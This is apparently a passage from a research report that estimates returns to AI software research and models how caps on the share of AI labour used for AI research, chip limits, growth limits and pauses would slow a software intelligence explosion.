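For efficiency, he takes a weighted average of four estimates. He gives half of the weight to the fall in inference needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues inferred this from the prices of open-weight models, after removing the effect of better hardware, and found a 3.2-fold improvement each year. He splits the other half equally among three estimates based on training: one for language models, one for computer vision, and one that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The average is a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold annual growth. Staff at frontier companies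 grew at a continuous rate of about 0.86, so the efficiency return is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a continuous growth rate of about 0.94 per year, which is very close to Tadepalli's average and serves as a rough check on it.

Estimating the capability return takes more steps. METR found that the length of task that frontier models can complete doubled every 131 days after 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He uses the time that skilled people took on METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the research work that still requires people. With his baseline value for how easily one task can replace another, these estimates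 give a capability return of 3.45.

This figure is well above 1, but it depends heavily on its inputs. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had started from one hour, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining human work, and the capability return would be 1.4. If he had also used METR's slower trend for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, the return would be 0.9. These are calculations from his formula and his alternative inputs. The distribution of real research tasks may also differ from that of METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring.

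Both of Tadepalli's returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws of his six inputs. The median efficiency return was again 1.07, but the median capability return was 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The lower of the two returns in each draw had a median of 0.99, even though each return's own median was above 1.

He also calculated how much knowing each input exactly would reduce the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty, and knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

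The 45% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. His range for staff growth is fairly narrow. A wider one would make that input more important, and is worth considering because the choice of which researchers to count can change the answer by more than a factor of four.

### Reasons the true value may be lower

Growing computing power may account for much of the measured progress in software. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the researchers explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

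An innovation is scale-dependent if its advantage over the old method changes with the size of the training run. Suppose a new design saves half of the computing power in a small run and 99% in a very large one. As training runs grow, the measured saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 100 without any new discovery. In a software intelligence explosion with fixed computing power, these gains would eventually stop because training runs could not keep growing.

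Counting only the improvements that don't depend on scale gives a growth rate of 0.09 a year, and dividing by Tadepalli's staff growth gives an r of 0.1. This probably underestimates r in a software intelligence explosion. The stock of chips would be fixed but very large, so a new method that works best in large runs would still deliver its full benefit. But such methods would be difficult to find. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most computing power to find and validate.

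Eth and Davidson also raise the possibility that diminishing returns could be steeper with fixed hardware than they were in the past. Each time researchers got access to larger machines, they could look for algorithms that nobody had been able to try before, and take the easy ones first. Fixed hardware would not provide a new supply of easy discoveries.

AI's contribution to research will also distort future estimates. Tadepalli counts only human staff, which is reasonable for a period when AI did little of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's share of research labour rose from 1% to 26% in a single year. Total research labour would then grow 34% more than the human staff did. A researcher who counted only people would put the growth of effort at 0.86 instead of 1.15, and would get an r of 1.07 instead of 0.80. Estimates that use data from 2026 will need figures for AI labour as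 well as for staff.

### Reasons the true value may be higher

Measures of training efficiency usually leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such innovation often improved performance in a particular domain by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally by as much as a 100-fold increase would have. The staff counts include the researchers who made these improvements, so leaving out their results makes research look less productive than it was. If such work added one more doubling of software each year, Tadepalli's efficiency return would rise from 1.07 to 1.9.

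This correction could be too large. Gains in one domain may not carry over to AI research, and several enhancements may overlap. Tadepalli's preferred data on inference may already include some of these enhancements, since the data compare finished models on the same test.

Counting only the staff of leading companies probably overstates the growth of research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that these companies also use ideas from universities and other fields, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly. For example, residual connections, which let information skip layers of a model, came from computer vision and are now common in language models. Including outside researchers would lower the estimated growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of r. A possible objection is that academic ideas are often much less useful, because nobody has shown that they work at the scale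 of frontier models.

The effect could be very large. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, a continuous rate of 0.21. The table shows the values of r calculated by dividing different combinations of growth rates, all taken from his paper.

| Measure of software progress | Sector-wide staff (0.21) | Frontier staff (0.86) | Frontier staff and compute (1.15) |
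|---|---|---|---|
| Only gains that don't depend on scale (0.09) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's average (0.92) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Inference efficiency (1.17) | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The left column is best read as an upper bound, because the whole sector includes many people who never work on frontier software. The choice of denominator matters about as much as the choice of numerator, and nobody has a good way to decide how much an outside researcher contributes.

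Counts of people or papers can mislead in other ways. When a company more than doubles its staff each year, new employees may be less experienced on average than existing staff. Effective research labour then grows more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Paper counts have the same problem if authors publish more minor papers over time. But if companies publish less of their best work, the number of papers grows more slowly than research effort, and the estimated r is too high.

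Most of the estimates also assume that software improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak, and suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If growth was speeding up, research effort was outpacing the growing difficulty, so r must have been higher than the simple ratio. If the growth rate of software rose by 10% a year, with β = 0.5 and staff growing at 0.85, the basic equation would give an r about 0.24 higher than the ratio, raising the staff-only estimate for OpenAI from 1.29 to 1.53.

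Returns to research can stay high for long periods, as they have in computer hardware. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates of r, about 7 for computing hardware overall and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, although these may be somewhat too high. A software r of 3 or 4 would therefore have a precedent, but chips and algorithms may have very different limits.

### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

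The data on training apply to the feedback loop only if an AI system's research value rises in proportion to its training compute. Ho and Whitfill make this assumption, as do Chan and colleagues.

An error in this assumption could bias estimates of r in either direction. If doubling the effective size of a training run produced a model worth four times as many researchers, estimates based on training efficiency would be half the true value. If the larger model were only 1.4 times as useful, the estimates would be twice the true value. Eth and Davidson expect such estimates to be too low, which is one reason they adjusted theirs upwards.

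Raw declines in the price of using AI models greatly overstate software progress. If the yearly declines of 9-fold to 900-fold were all software progress, Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would imply an r between 2.6 and 7.9. Some of the decline came from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Developers also used more computing power in training so that smaller models could do the same job, which they couldn't keep doing at the same rate with a fixed supply of chips. After removing the hardware effect, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found improvements of about threefold a year, close to the rate for training.

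This agreement is reassuring, but the inference data cover only open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025. The rate also depends strongly on the score that models must reach. Tadepalli divides it by staff growth measured since late 2022, so the numerator and denominator of his ratio cover different periods.

### Extrapolating to a much larger workforce

All these estimates come from settings where research staff at most doubled or tripled each year. Jones designed his equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers and productivity both grow by a few per cent a year. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, full automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 900, an increase that would take eight years at the growth rate of OpenAI's staff.

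Ho and Whitfill object that the equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it allows any amount of software progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A forecast could therefore overestimate the speed of progress even if its value for r were correct.

They are less sure about the effect of making AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous. If intelligence is especially valuable in research, a historical estimate of r based on the number of researchers is too low. But measuring progress by the intelligence of AI systems instead of their efficiency would probably show slower growth and a lower r.

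The historical values also cannot hold as software approaches its ceiling, though Eth and Davidson see no reason for that ceiling to be close to human ability. They argue that a historical estimate is more likely to hold if full automation comes soon, because researchers will have used up fewer of the possible improvements by then.

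## What a cap does in the basic model

With a starting share and a value for r, a modeller can calculate what happens if a regulator or a company caps the research share. No published run appears to do this. The nearest published work limits chips, software or growth instead, but one of its estimates is a useful check on the basic equation.

### The nearest published runs

Epoch AI doesn't mention a cap on research in its descriptions of the four reports listed on the Full Takeoff Model's website. The reports cover 10,000 runs with random parameters, the same exercise with more aggressive assumptions about the computing power needed for full automation, a test of which parameters matter most, and a side-by-side comparison of scenarios.

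The other candidate is a policy proposal from July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would arrive in 2030 in the group's scenario. The plan contains several numerical limits:

- The countries hold growth in the production of robots and computing power to a factor of four a year, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*. In 2032 the United States may have the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI.
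- Nations limit growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

Neither limit sets the fraction of AI labour that may go into research.

In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of Plan A's modellers says that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the agreement, and about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The 10% reflects both slow research and the risk of getting caught, so we can't tell from it how much of the delay comes from the shortage of computing power.

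Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which criticises the plan for letting computing power build up while software progress pauses, gives a more useful number. It reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In the basic equation, ten times as much research compute multiplies the pace by 10^λ, so a factor of five corresponds to a λ of 0.7. By the same estimate, cutting computing power to a tenth would make the explosion take about five times as long. The estimate covers computing power for all purposes, including experiments and training, so cutting only the AI labour would probably slow the explosion less.

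Numbers below without a named source are calculated from the basic equation, assuming full automation and a fixed stock of chips unless otherwise stated.

### A constant cap

Chan and colleagues run a model without a cap. They average the central estimates of Ho and Whitfill, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, in line with the recent pace of software progress, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, take about 17 months.

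The basic equation was:

g = δ × (sK)^λ × A^(λ − β)

Suppose a cap halves s. At every software level A, the growth rate is then 2^λ times lower than it would have been without the cap. Since this factor is the same at every level, each doubling takes longer by the same proportion, and so does the whole run:

time with the cap / time without it = (old share / new share)^λ

The table applies this to nine doublings. In every row, r = 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months without a cap. Only λ differs between rows.

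| λ | Where the value comes from | No cap | Share halved | Share cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Chan and colleagues' run | 17 months | 45 months | about 430 months |
| 0.7 | Implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate | 25 months | 41 months | about 125 months |
| 0.5 | Assumed, close to the usual 0.6 | 28 months | 40 months | about 90 months |
| 0.3 | Davidson and Houlden's median, after allowing for scarce experiments | 33 months | 40 months | about 65 months |

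Halving the share gives 40 to 45 months in every row. A lower λ makes the run without a cap slower, because progress accelerates less, but it also makes the cap less effective. These two effects nearly cancel when the share is halved, but not when it is cut to a tenth, where the run takes anywhere from about five to 36 years. A modeller who is unsure about λ can therefore estimate the length of the run much more precisely under a mild cap than under a severe one.

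The 36-year figure comes from a λ above 1, which is doubtful for a huge workforce. The lower rows are more believable, so in this model a tenfold cut probably adds several years rather than decades.

The cap doesn't change the exponent on A, so the condition for acceleration is still r > 1. In Chan and colleagues' run, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, with or without the cap. Without a cap, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the equation reaches infinity after about 19 months. With the share cut to a tenth, the first doubling takes almost ten years and the equation reaches infinity after about 40 years.

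So r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ determines how much a cap slows it. If λ is 0.5 and r is lowered to 0.8, progress decelerates. Nine doublings then take 59 months without a cap and 186 months with a cap that cuts the share to a tenth of its uncapped level. The cap makes the run 3.2 times as long, the same factor as when r is 1.39. Being sure that r is above or below 1 is therefore not enough to conclude that a cap would be useless.

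Davidson and Houlden assume in their simulation that people never pause the process to understand new systems or check that they are safe. A cap would be one way to add some time for this.

The date of the cap matters when progress is accelerating, because the early doublings take most of the time. With λ = 0.5, the first five doublings take 19 of the 28 months. If a regulator waits until then and cuts the share to a tenth, the last four doublings take 31 months instead of 10, for a total of 49. The same cut at the start would make the total 90 months.

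### A share that falls as software improves

A constant cap slows an accelerating process but leaves it accelerating. To keep the growth rate steady, the research share has to fall as software improves. The rule follows from setting the growth rate in the basic equation to a constant. The gain from a higher A then has to cancel the loss from a lower sK, which requires:

sK ∝ A^−(1 − 1/r)

With a fixed stock of chips, this is a rule for the share itself. The table shows what it requires.

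| r | Change in the share per doubling of software | Share left after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | may rise by 19% | 476% |
| 1.0 | none | 100% |
| 1.2 | falls by 11% | 35% |
| 1.39 | falls by 18% | 17% |
| 1.9 | falls by 28% | 5% |

If r is below 1, the developer could use a growing share for research without speeding up progress.

The number of AI researchers can grow even as the share falls. At r = 1.39, each doubling of software doubles the work the chips can do, while the share falls by 18%. Research labour therefore grows by about 65%, just enough to make up for the harder problems.

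With this rule and a first doubling of 4.5 months, every doubling takes 4.5 months, so nine take about 40 months. Halving the share once and leaving it there takes about as long in total, but the doublings get faster. With λ = 1.40, the first takes a year and the ninth takes six weeks. If people need time to test each generation of AI before the next one arrives, the falling share gives them much more of it at the end, when the systems are most capable.

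λ does not appear in the rule. This is convenient, because the historical data say little about λ on its own. But the rule does need r, and estimates of r are uncertain enough to cause trouble. Suppose a regulator believes that r is 1.2 and lowers the share by 11% per doubling, but r is really 1.9. With λ = 0.5, each doubling then takes about 10% less time than the last. Without any limit it would take 15% less, so the schedule has removed only about a third of the acceleration.

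The regulator could correct the schedule after seeing how fast software improves, but the size of the correction depends on λ. If progress is 10% too fast, research compute must fall by 17% when λ is 0.5, but by only 7% when λ is 1.40. A regulator who guessed λ wrong would need several rounds of correction, which would be manageable with a doubling time of 4.5 months but much harder if it had already shrunk to a few weeks.

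### When the number of chips grows

Under a cap on the share, research labour can still grow if total AI labour grows, and developers keep buying chips. Suppose that in one year a developer's inference compute grows 3.3-fold and its software level triples. Its total AI labour is then 9.9 times as large, and so is its research labour if the share stays at 1%.

The equation gives the fall in the share s needed to keep the growth rate steady. At r = 1.39, the tripling of software requires sK to fall to 73% of its old value. K has grown 3.3-fold over the same period, so s has to fall to 0.73 / 3.3, or about 22%, of its old value. The table continues the example for three years.

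| Year | Total AI labour | Research share | Research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.22% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 98 | 0.05% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 970 | 0.011% | 11 |

(Both kinds of labour are relative to their own starting level.)

Most of the cut offsets the new chips. If the regulator had limited the computing power that runs research agents, instead of their share of the total, the limit would have had to fall by only 27% in the first year, and it would not have depended on how many chips the developer buys for its customers. A percentage cap that sounds strict can become loose within a year or two without the developer breaking any rule.

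If the share stays constant while the number of chips grows, progress can speed up even when r is below 1. With r = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, a 3.3-fold increase in chips and a threefold improvement in software make progress about 1.6 times as fast after a year. The threshold of r = 1 applies only when the number of chips is fixed.

Under Plan A, the stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that, according to figures from the plan that Forethought quotes. It is about 100 times as large by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. Just to keep research compute constant, the research share would have to fall to about a hundredth of its starting level by 2033 and about a ten-thousandth by 2040.

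The extra chips would also make the end of a cap more dangerous. With the AI Futures Project's factor of five, Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast if the agreement broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year could then take as little as a day. Ending a cap on the share carries the same danger even without new chips. If a developer that had kept to 1% suddenly put half its AI labour into research, progress would become 7 times as fast with λ = 0.5, and 15 times as fast with λ = 0.7.

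### Human researchers as a floor

The basic equation has no human researchers, so a share of zero would mean no progress. In the mixed form, human researchers keep working whatever the cap is, so research labour can't fall below their number, H.

If a company has 5,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 20 million more, AI labour matches human labour when 0.025% of it (5,000 / 20 million) goes to research. The table shows what other shares would add, assuming λ = 0.5 and AI systems that can do everything the human researchers do.

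| Research share | AI researchers | AI and human researchers | Pace compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.0025% | 500 | 5,500 | 1.05 times |
| 0.025% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 times |
| 0.25% | 50,000 | 55,000 | 3.3 times |
| 1% | 200,000 | 205,000 | 6.4 times |
| 10% | 2 million | 2,005,000 | 20 times |

Most of the slowdown from a cap occurs at shares well above the one where AI labour matches human labour. Lowering the share from 10% to 0.25% makes progress six times slower, while lowering it from 0.025% to zero makes it only 1.4 times slower. Below about 0.025%, a stricter cap mostly adds to the cost of enforcement.

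The formula for a constant cap therefore works only while AI does nearly all the research. Suppose a company spends 0.025% of its AI labour on improving AI, which gives it 5,000 AI researchers alongside 5,000 human ones, and it has to cut that share by 90%. Progress would slow to 32% of its old pace according to the formula, but only to 74% once the human researchers are included.

The matching point depends on the size of the AI workforce. It is 0.25% at the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, 2 million, and 0.0025% at the high end, 200 million. It also falls as AI labour grows. With the 9.9-fold yearly growth of the earlier example, a share of 0.025% would supply about ten times as many AI researchers as human ones after a year.

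The number of human researchers also affects when acceleration begins. AI must first supply 1/r of research labour, which is 72% at r = 1.39. With 5,000 human researchers, that takes about 13,000 AI researchers, or 0.06% of AI labour. A cap of 0.01% would allow 2,000, so acceleration could not begin until software had improved more than sixfold. The human researchers could achieve that with help from the 2,000 AI researchers, and acceleration would then begin under the same cap.

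Chan and colleagues start the run without a cap at today's pace, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. Today's pace comes from several thousand human researchers and a limited amount of AI labour. If a fully automated company progresses at the same pace, its AI systems must be doing about as much research as those people do now, which takes only about 0.025% of 20 million researcher-equivalents. In that sense, the run already has a very low research share.

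A company that put 1% of its AI labour into research would have about 40 times as much research labour. With λ = 0.5, its first doubling would take three weeks, and nine doublings would take four and a half months. Halving the share to 0.5% would lengthen the nine doublings to a little over six months, still much less than the 28 months in the table of constant caps. With a 1% share and λ = 1.40, the first doubling would take less than a day, which is hard to believe.

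The model's ratios are therefore more reliable than its estimates in months. The equation implies that halving a large share multiplies the length of any run by 2^λ, but calculating that length in months requires a separate estimate of the speed of progress at the starting share.

### Limits on labour, growth or capability

A regulator could limit capability growth directly instead of capping the share. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given time. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses at chosen capability levels.

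The table compares several limits at r = 1.39 and λ = 0.5, again with a fixed stock of chips and no human researchers. If a limit doesn't specify a starting point, the starting point is set so that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Limit | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, constant share | 4.5 months | 2.1 months | 28 months |
| Share halved and then constant | 6.4 months | 2.9 months | 40 months |
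| Share falls by 18% per doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40 months |
| Software may double once every six months | 6 months | 6 months | 54 months |
| Research labour may double once a year | 4.5 months | 7.7 months | 57 months |
| Research labour stays fixed | 4.5 months | 33 months | 134 months |

Fixing the absolute amount of AI research labour is the most restrictive of these, because it removes the feedback loop. Each doubling then takes 28% longer than the last. Chan and colleagues point out that even today's rate of efficiency improvement could expand a fully automated research workforce 100-fold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. During such an expansion, a company under this limit would have to move 99% of its AI researchers to other work.

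This cap differs from a limit on the number of chips used for research. Suppose a regulator lets a company run its research agents on at most 10,000 chips. When the software becomes twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research, so the loop continues and progress accelerates if r is above 1. A chip limit is equivalent to spending a constant share of a fixed stock of chips on research. It is also far easier to check, because an inspector can count chips, but counting researcher-equivalents requires first measuring how good the software is.

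A limit on the growth of research labour falls between these two. Progress settles at r times the growth rate of labour, where the extra labour just offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. If research labour is allowed to double once a year and r is 1.39, software eventually doubles 1.39 times a year, or once every 8.6 months. If r is 1.9, the doubling time is 6.3 months. An error in r changes the final speed proportionally but can't cause runaway growth, so such errors are less serious under this limit than under a schedule for the share. If Plan A's permits cover only computing power, its yearly doubling is less strict than it sounds, because research labour would grow faster than computing power whenever software improved.

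Limiting the gain in capability requires no knowledge of r or λ. It also covers gains from human researchers, new chips and lucky discoveries, which a cap on the share doesn't control. But it depends on a good measure of capability. If software doubles every 4.5 months, the monthly gain is about 17%. Published estimates of yearly software progress differ more than tenfold depending on what they count, so a monthly limit would often be smaller than the measurement error. The regulator would also learn that a company had exceeded the limit only after the company had built the more capable system.

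A company could also respect a limit on capability while its researchers kept making discoveries it was not yet allowed to use. Forethought raises this problem about Plan A, in which companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and the participating countries decide which are too dangerous to use. The banned techniques pile up, and anyone who broke the agreement could apply them all at once. A cap on the research share leaves a smaller stock of unused ideas because it slows discovery.

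Pauses have a simpler effect on the timetable. If a regulator required six-month pauses after the third and sixth doublings, the unrestricted run in the table would take 40 months instead of 28. The added 12 months would not depend on λ or r, because the doublings themselves would be as fast as before. The delay would be real only if research stopped too, since otherwise the company could use the pauses to prepare the next doublings.

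Forethought also compares pausing software with banning new computing power while letting software improve slowly. In the basic equation, the ban fixes K instead of s or A. The ban limits how fast progress could become if the agreement failed, since there would be no reserve of chips to switch to research. Forethought is unsure which is safer, because extra computing power may allow AI systems whose reasoning people can read more easily. It leans towards limiting chips first, since a government that changed its mind could add chips later, while people would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

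## How experiments, parallel work and training time change the effect of a cap

In the basic model, a smaller research share slows every doubling of software by the same factor, because research labour is the only input and more of it always helps. Real research also needs computing power for experiments, can use only so many researchers at once, and has to wait while new models train. Adding these limits one at a time shows that a loose cap may slow progress much less than in the basic model, while a tight one can still slow it a lot.

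### Experiments as a second input

Economists often combine two inputs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies it to AI research. With E for experiment compute and L for AI labour, research input F is:

F = [w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E and L are multiples of their starting levels, so F starts at 1. The weight w is the importance of experiments relative to labour. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

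At ρ = 0 the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, E^w × L^(1 − w), which Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation. Ten times as much labour then always multiplies research input by 10^(1 − w). If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and with experiment compute fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise F above w^(1/ρ).

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, raising AI labour to 1,000 times its starting level makes progress about 4.9 times as fast as at the start. If a cap cuts the labour to 100 times its starting level, progress is still 3.9 times as fast. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the same cap lowers the pace from 32 times to 10 times the starting pace. The table extends the comparison to other values.

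| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 330 | 35 | 4.6 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2 |

(All of this is arithmetic on the formula with equal weights. It compares paces at the same software level and assumes that the pace is proportional to F. If λ is 0.6, so that larger research efforts involve some duplication, the cut from 1,000 to 100 at ρ = −0.4 slows progress by 12% instead of 19%.)

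If experiments are a serious bottleneck, a cap may have little effect until it is tight. At ρ = −0.4, the first tenfold cut reduces the pace by about a fifth. A second tenfold cut, down to 10 times the starting labour, brings the total reduction to half.

The effect of a constant cap also shrinks over time if experiment compute stays fixed. Once software has improved tenfold, the capped developer has 1,000 times the starting labour and the uncapped one has 10,000 times. At ρ = −0.4 their paces are 4.9 and 5.3, so the cap slows progress by only 9%. By then both developers have plenty of AI labour and are held back by the wait for experiment results.

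### How low the ceiling might be

Epoch AI argued for a severe bottleneck in a blog post that Forethought quotes. It cited Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, Epoch AI argued, an explosion driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. It used manufacturing only as an example, because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Davidson was not sure how Epoch AI got less than tenfold, but he calculated that the pace could never exceed about six times today's.

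He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He thinks these ceilings are too low. If trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today, they could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he prefers a range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ.

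Some of his other arguments concern how economists get their estimates:

- The data usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold. A software intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten.
- Most studies look at what happens within a year or so. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around an input that has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.
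- The studies measure the effect of more workers and not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

The extrapolation argument is hard to dispute. It is mainly a reason to put little trust in a value of ρ estimated from factory data, and it doesn't support a high ceiling over a low one. The point about smarter workers matters for a cap, because a cap reduces the amount of AI labour without making each system less capable.

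Davidson also argues that the scarce input is the number of experiments rather than computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips, so better software increases both AI labour and the number of experiments. If both double, F doubles whatever ρ is, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the basic model. A constant cap would also keep its full effect, because the ratio of AI labour to experiments would no longer change. In the example with ρ = −0.4, the capped developer would stay 19% slower at every software level.

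A sceptic could reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that efficiency gains don't make these more numerous as long as the largest runs keep using as much computing power. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller tests. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a fair point about the world as a whole but a weaker one about a single company, which may have kept up its number of large experiments by spending more.

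The effect of a cap varies a good deal even within Davidson's preferred range for ρ. Cutting labour from 1,000 to 100 times its starting level slows progress by a factor of 1.7 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 at ρ = 0. Davidson writes that the choice of ρ within this range makes little difference early in an explosion, when labour has grown 10-fold to 1,000-fold. But when labour has grown 1,000-fold, the uncapped pace is 10 times the starting pace at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0.

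The weight w deserves as much attention as ρ. Equal weights assume that labour and experiments currently matter equally. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 for computing power at OpenAI, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls from 5.7 to 2.7. With a weight of 0.3 it rises to 20. (These are again calculations from the formula.)

Davidson is quite uncertain, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. In a later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Their simulation reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. However, higher output also pays for more research in their model, so the result is weak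 evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

### Estimates from AI companies

Factories may be a poor guide, but σ can also be estimated from how much AI companies choose to spend on researchers and on computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) does this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

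The method assumes companies minimise costs. When computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, they buy more of it per researcher, and σ measures how much more. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing power, a company with a σ of 0.7 will use about 5 times as much computing power per researcher, and one with a σ of 2.58 about 380 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. With raw computing power as the research input, they got 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that researchers and computing power replace each other easily. They then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model, and got −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers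 add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages as the models grew. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power as its relative price fell, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. They also spent a growing share on near-frontier experiments despite the rising relative price, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

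For a cap, the two estimates have opposite implications. Cutting AI labour from 1,000 to 100 times its starting level makes progress about nine times slower if σ is 2.58, and has no effect if σ is zero. They also lead to different conditions for acceleration on fixed hardware. In the symbols of the basic equation, with w as the weight on experiments, Whitfill and Wu's conditions are:

| σ | Progress accelerates without limit if |
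|---|---|
| above 1 | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | r > 1 / (1 − w) |
| below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because a constant human workforce would then be enough for an explosion. All three conditions leave out Davidson's point that better software could also make experiments need less compute.

Neither estimate is solid. The version based on raw computing power has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, and σ changed enormously. The near-frontier version depends more on guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This contradicts You's estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments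 as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, it could distort both estimates, especially the near-frontier one.

They write that the results hold up qualitatively in all the variations they tried. This is true of the near-frontier version, but not of the one using raw computing power, where one alternative way of calculating prices lowers σ from above 1 to 0.89. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49. Modellers studying the effect of a cap should test σ well below 1 as well as σ at 1 or above, since the company data don't rule out either.

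### Why a capped spending share gives the wrong answer

In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, how strongly research responds to better AI depends on S_K, the fraction of research spending that goes to inference for AI researchers. A cap modelled as a lower S_K would appear to weaken the loop in proportion to the cut and, if strict enough, to push it below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

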